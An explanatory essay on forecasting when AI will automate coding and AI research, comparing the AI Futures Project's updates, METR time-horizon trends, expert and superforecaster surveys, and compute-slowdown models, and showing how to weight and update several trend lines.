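### How the AI Futures forecasts moved

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecasts the arrival of an automated coder, which it defines as AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for coding. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives several reasons, including faster growth in METR's time horizon. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland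 cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one.

The formula can be used to calculate the effect of each of Kokotajlo's changes under plain exponential growth. Starting from 1 hour 10 minutes, it takes 12.3 doublings to reach a three-year horizon. Shortening each doubling by 1.5 months brings that date forward by 18 months. Lowering the requirement to one year removes 1.6 doublings, which brings it forward by another 6 months. Even with both changes, the date is September 2029, more than a year after his median. His date is earlier presumably because his model allows growth to speed up. Thomas Kwa of METR points out that the setting for this speed-up can move the automated coder's arrival anywhere between 2028 and 2050, and that there is little data for choosing the setting.

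By August, the forecasters wanted a better yardstick. As Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledge, nobody knows which time horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means AI gives no help, so they assume that the excess over 1 grows exponentially. The number of doublings left is

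$$\log_2\frac{U_{\text{target}}-1}{U_{\text{now}}-1}$$

where $U$ is the uplift. Kokotajlo's simple version sets the target at 20. The table applies the formula from mid-August 2026 with three sets of inputs that he discusses.

| Current uplift | Doubling time of the excess | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (Anthropic staff survey) | 3.5 months | May 2027 |
| 2 (Kokotajlo's median) | 5 months | May 2028 |
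| 1.04 (his rough lower bound) | 5 months | April 2030 |

This method has a clearer target than the time horizon does, but a less certain starting point. The forecasters also extrapolated AI companies' revenue. Each forecaster then weighted the three methods, and the model combined the results. Kokotajlo was struck that all three gave him nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. But he had guessed the inputs to all three himself. He and his colleagues admit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they may have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results first.

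METR's assessment of Anthropic changed their forecasts much more. It led Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, to conclude that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. At that point, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The new post compares several methods:

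| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI by November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of AI's "research taste" (judgment about which experiments to run) | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's levels of automation | late 2027 |
| Exponential growth in the uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |

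The dates span well over a year, although they all rely heavily on evidence about one company. The earliest, February, is the hardest to trust. Even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November, so the February date comes from a few unusual runs of a model that had just predicted poorly. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, which implies slower growth since then, the forecast moved later. They investigated why the model was wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

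Other readers of METR's assessment drew weaker conclusions. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), one sceptic of such scenarios objected that METR's redacted report "is missing too much".

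### Definitions and the expert panels

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting events). In the survey of April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date for it is 2050, and the superforecasters' is 2047.

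Part of the gap between 2027 and 2050 comes from the definitions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the panel's AGI must be on sale, cost at most five times as much as human labour, and outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation on at least 90% of their useful tasks. A superhuman AI researcher, by contrast, has to master only one occupation, and a company could keep it secret. The AI Futures dates also assume development goes as fast as technically feasible, while the panel's forecasts include any delays from regulation or public opposition.

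Another difference is that the survey's wording requires panelists to predict whether their colleagues will agree that AGI exists. A comment on the forum post *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* notes that questions about other people's views can encourage honest answers. But experts may take years to agree on whether a system qualifies as AGI.

Definitions also affect the forecasts on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions. One of its questions is about "weakly general" AI, which has to pass a set of language, exam and video-game tests. Another is about a general AI system that must also be able to assemble a complicated model car. Users have tended to put these milestones years apart. Different readings of the same trend can't explain this gap, since it exists among users of the same site.

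But definitions don't explain all of the disagreement between AI Futures and the panel. AI Futures also forecasts AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, which is arguably harder to achieve than the panel's AGI. Its forecasters give this a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, while the median expert's answers on the panel imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039.

One survey question used METR's own measure, which avoids most of the problem with definitions. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which implies a doubling time of about 7 months, close to METR's long-run trend. Yet the median expert did not expect an 8-hour horizon until 2030. Going from 3.4 to 8 hours takes 1.2 doublings, so the doubling time after 2026 would be at least 29 months, even if the horizon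 reached 8 hours at the start of 2030. The two medians may come from different people, but together they imply a sharp slowdown.

On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes. Even if the horizon doubled only every 196 days, it would reach 8 hours by the end of January 2027. The median superforecaster expected this in 2028 and the median member of the public in 2037. These forecasters expected slower progress than the trend implies and were not just defining progress differently, although some may have doubted that METR would be able to measure such long horizons.

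### If computing power grows more slowly

A constant doubling time assumes that whatever drives the growth will keep up its pace. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, calculate what happens if computing power does not. In their model, the time horizon $h$ depends on training compute $C$ multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms, $A$. Algorithms improve according to

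$$\dot A \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

This has the same form as the equation for new ideas in the debate about research productivity, but the input $E$ is computing power for experiments instead of people. Over time, the growth rate of $A$ settles at $\lambda/\beta$ times that of $E$. If training and experimental compute both grow at rate $g$, and a 1% rise in $AC$ lengthens the horizon by $\gamma$%, the growth rate of the horizon is

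$$g_h = \gamma\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)g$$

With the paper's values of 0.454 for $\gamma$ and about 0.95 for $\lambda/\beta$, the horizon grows 0.89 times as fast as compute on a logarithmic scale. More importantly, halving the growth rate of compute halves that of the horizon.

The result depends on $\gamma$ staying constant. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in training compute but use the same algorithms. The logarithm of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, with an $R^2$ of 0.91, but levelled off somewhat at the top. The $R^2$ rose to 0.95 after an adjustment for how well each model's size suited its amount of training data. This support is modest because they tested only two families and estimated most of the horizons from other benchmarks.

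The forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections, which imply that compute growth slows from about 2028. A one-month horizon at 50% success then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and one at 80% success arrives seven years later than on the simple trend. If $\gamma$ falls as compute rises, as the levelling-off weakly suggests, the delays grow, and a one-week horizon at 50% success arrives seven years late instead of two.

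A slowdown delays distant milestones most, because it affects only the doublings that remain when it begins. Suppose the horizon starts at Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours and doubles every 196 days until the start of 2028, then every 392 days. A one-month horizon comes 7 weeks later than it would have without the slowdown, a one-year horizon two years later, and a 125-year horizon nearly six years later. The delay also depends on the current level and the pace of progress before 2028, because a longer horizon at the start of the slowdown leaves fewer doublings to reach each milestone.

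The model's main assumption is that computing power, not research labour, limits the search for better algorithms. This rules out AI speeding up its own development, a feedback that the AI Futures forecasts rely on. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their results hold only without this feedback. When they added human researchers to the model, halving compute growth still cut the horizon's growth by about 45%, but this calculation leaves out a growing workforce of AI researchers.

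METR's evidence from Anthropic fits the model poorly, because progress there sped up without faster growth in training compute. Compute could still limit progress later. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR saw no sign of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. METR has little confidence in this conclusion and has changed its mind about possible obstacles several times. The 12 months would also end before the slowdown that OpenAI's projections imply.

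### How trend lines and experts have done so far

Experts who expected less progress than the trend implied have often been wrong about AI. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. According to the institute, superforecasters had given this result a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%. Claude Mythos Preview almost reached the 2026 survey panel's median forecast for the end of the year more than seven months early.

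Even trend lines have been too low when they started too early. Extending the growth from 2019 to 2025 gave a 50% horizon of just under 20 hours for the end of 2026. The forum post *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes raising this to 24 hours in case growth had sped up, with a 20th to 80th percentile range of 15 to 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours soon afterwards, and within a month the author concluded that the raised forecast was too low.

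These examples favour trend lines over intuition, but people are more likely to write about surprising successes than about forecasts that came true or progress that came late. Other forecasts have been too fast. OpenAI's 2018 trend in training compute rose far faster than actual training compute did over the following five years. *AI 2027* was also too fast, and its own authors estimated in August that progress was running at 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

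A more basic objection is that the trend may measure the wrong thing. Naam calculates that *AI 2027* overestimated the length of real research tasks that AI can complete by a factor of more than 100. A constant 100-fold gap would equal 6.6 doublings, or a delay of 2.4 years at 131 days per doubling. But Naam argues that the gap is growing, which would lengthen the delay.

OpenAI's records of real research tasks show how much this argument depends on the success rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that agents' success on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. We can fit METR's kind of curve through the two rates for each month, placing each group of tasks at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale:

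| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time | One-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min | 5 months | 2029 |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months | 2041 |

At a 50% success rate, the horizon's doubling time falls between METR's estimates of 131 and 196 days. At 80%, the horizon barely changes, as Naam found, because success improved more on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve of success against task length. Four percentages can't support a forecast for 2041, and the 80% horizons lie far outside the data's range of two to eight hours. Still, both rows come from the same records, so someone could cite OpenAI's data as evidence of either rapid or slow progress.

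Averages also hide large differences between kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for running finished models. Newsroom America reports that AI models did worse than people when METR asked them to score philosophical arguments.

An AI system with a one-month time horizon may not be able to do a month-long job. METR's tasks are self-contained, as Kwa points out, while most projects that take people months require collaboration. Even if a system had a three-year horizon, it would be unclear whether it could replace an employee entirely or would need regular feedback from a manager, because none of METR's tasks involve a back-and-forth with a person.

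### Combining several readings

A forecaster who can't choose between these trends can weight each one and combine the resulting probabilities. This is better than averaging the doubling times. Averaging 89, 131 and 196 days gives a single date in July 2027, which hides the disagreement between the trends and ignores the possibility that a curve never reaches the target.

In a small example for a one-month horizon at 50% success, each of the three doubling times gets 30% of the weight, and an S-curve with a ceiling below one month gets the other 10%. Each doubling time's weight is split equally between the two starting levels for Claude Opus 4.6, which are 12 hours on all tasks and 7 hours 11 minutes on private tasks.

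| Doubling time and starting level | Date | Weight | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days, all tasks | January 2027 | 15% | 15% |
| 89 days, private tasks | March 2027 | 15% | 30% |
| 131 days, all tasks | June 2027 | 15% | 45% |
| 131 days, private tasks | September 2027 | 15% | 60% |
| 196 days, all tasks | February 2028 | 15% | 75% |
| 196 days, private tasks | July 2028 | 15% | 90% |
| S-curve | never | 10% | 100% |

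The median arrival date is September 2027, with a 30% chance of arrival by March 2027 and a 25% chance of no arrival before July 2028. The weights are judgments, so the forecaster should publish them and show how other weights would change the forecast. For example, doubling the S-curve's weight to 20% leaves the median unchanged but doubles the chance of no arrival at all.

Methods that share data shouldn't each get full weight in a forecast. The AI Futures methods based on Anthropic's figures would all be wrong if those figures were misleading, so adding another such method should hardly change the forecast. The forecaster should also allow for mistakes that affect every method. Brendan Halstead of AI Futures did this in August when he cut the model's probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

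The weights should change as new results arrive, and the forecaster can work out beforehand which results would change them most. Starting from 12 hours, the three doubling times predict that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 will be about 156, 68 or 38 hours. Suppose that both the starting horizon and the new measurement are accurate to within a factor of two. Each trend's weight should then be multiplied by roughly $e^{-d^2}$, where $d$ is the distance in doublings between its prediction and the result, and the weights rescaled to add up to 100%. If the three trends start with equal weights and the result is 40 hours, they change as follows:

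| Doubling time | Weight before | After, if accurate within a factor of 2 | After, if accurate within a factor of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 33% | 1% | 17% |
| 131 days | 33% | 35% | 38% |
| 196 days | 33% | 64% | 45% |

An accurate measurement would nearly rule out the fastest trend, while a rough one would only make it less likely. Actual measurements may be closer to the rough case. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) raise the problem of measurement in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, and METR's range for GPT-5.6 Sol ran from 5 to 40 hours under its standard scoring rule.

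A 40-hour result at the end of 2026 would be weak evidence for or against the S-curve, which could still be rising then. Results at the end of 2027 would be more informative, because even on the slowest of the three trends, the horizon would be about 140 hours by then. If the best model then managed only 30 hours, more than two doublings less, we should give the S-curve a probability much higher than 10%.
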